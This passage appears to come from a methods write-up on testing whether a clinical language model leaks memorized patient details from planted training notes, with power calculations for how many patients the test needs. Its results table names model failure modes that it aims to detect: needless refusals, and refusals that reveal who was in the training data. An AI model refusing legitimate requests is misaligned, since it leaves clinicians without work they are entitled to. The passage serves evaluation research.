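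They should also check whether replies differ between held-back patients with and without planted notes. Refusal rates, length and response time are easy to compare. To catch subtler differences, they could remove the names from the replies and train a classifier to guess which patients had planted notes. An AUROC close to 0.5 on patients it hadn't trained on would mean that the classifier did about as well as chance.

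Different failures would have different explanations:

| Result after response training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Few leaks for planted patients used in response training, many for those held back | The model learned a list of people to protect |
| Few leaks for any planted patient, but more refusals for them than for other patients | The model learned to react to recall, and its refusals reveal who was in the data |
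| Few leaks and equal treatment, but many needless refusals | The model learned to avoid the subject |
| Few leaks, equal treatment and few needless refusals | The model learned to rely on the request and chart |

### How many patients the test needs

Finding no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

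p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 held-back patients, p is about 0.1%. The next table shows what a clean result could still allow.

| Patients tested without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, about patients whose notes were in the training data. A test on letters that found no leaked details wouldn't set a limit on how often details leak when someone pastes in the opening of a note.

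The trials also have to be independent. Asking ten questions about each of 300 patients would produce 3,000 replies, but a model that had memorized one patient's record might leak it in all ten. In the worst case, the test would be no more informative than 300 trials, and the limit would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Training results can also vary by chance, as they did for the German discharge summaries, so researchers would need to repeat the whole experiment several times with different random starting points.

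The same 3,000 patients per group would measure the other outcomes fairly well. If the model needlessly refused 1% of requests with a chart attached, the plausible range would be about 0.6% to 1.4%. If it declined about 5% of letters in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.1 percentage points. If there were a real gap of that size, such as 6.1% for planted patients and 5% for others, one refusal would raise the estimated chance that someone was in the training data from 1% to only about 1.2%.
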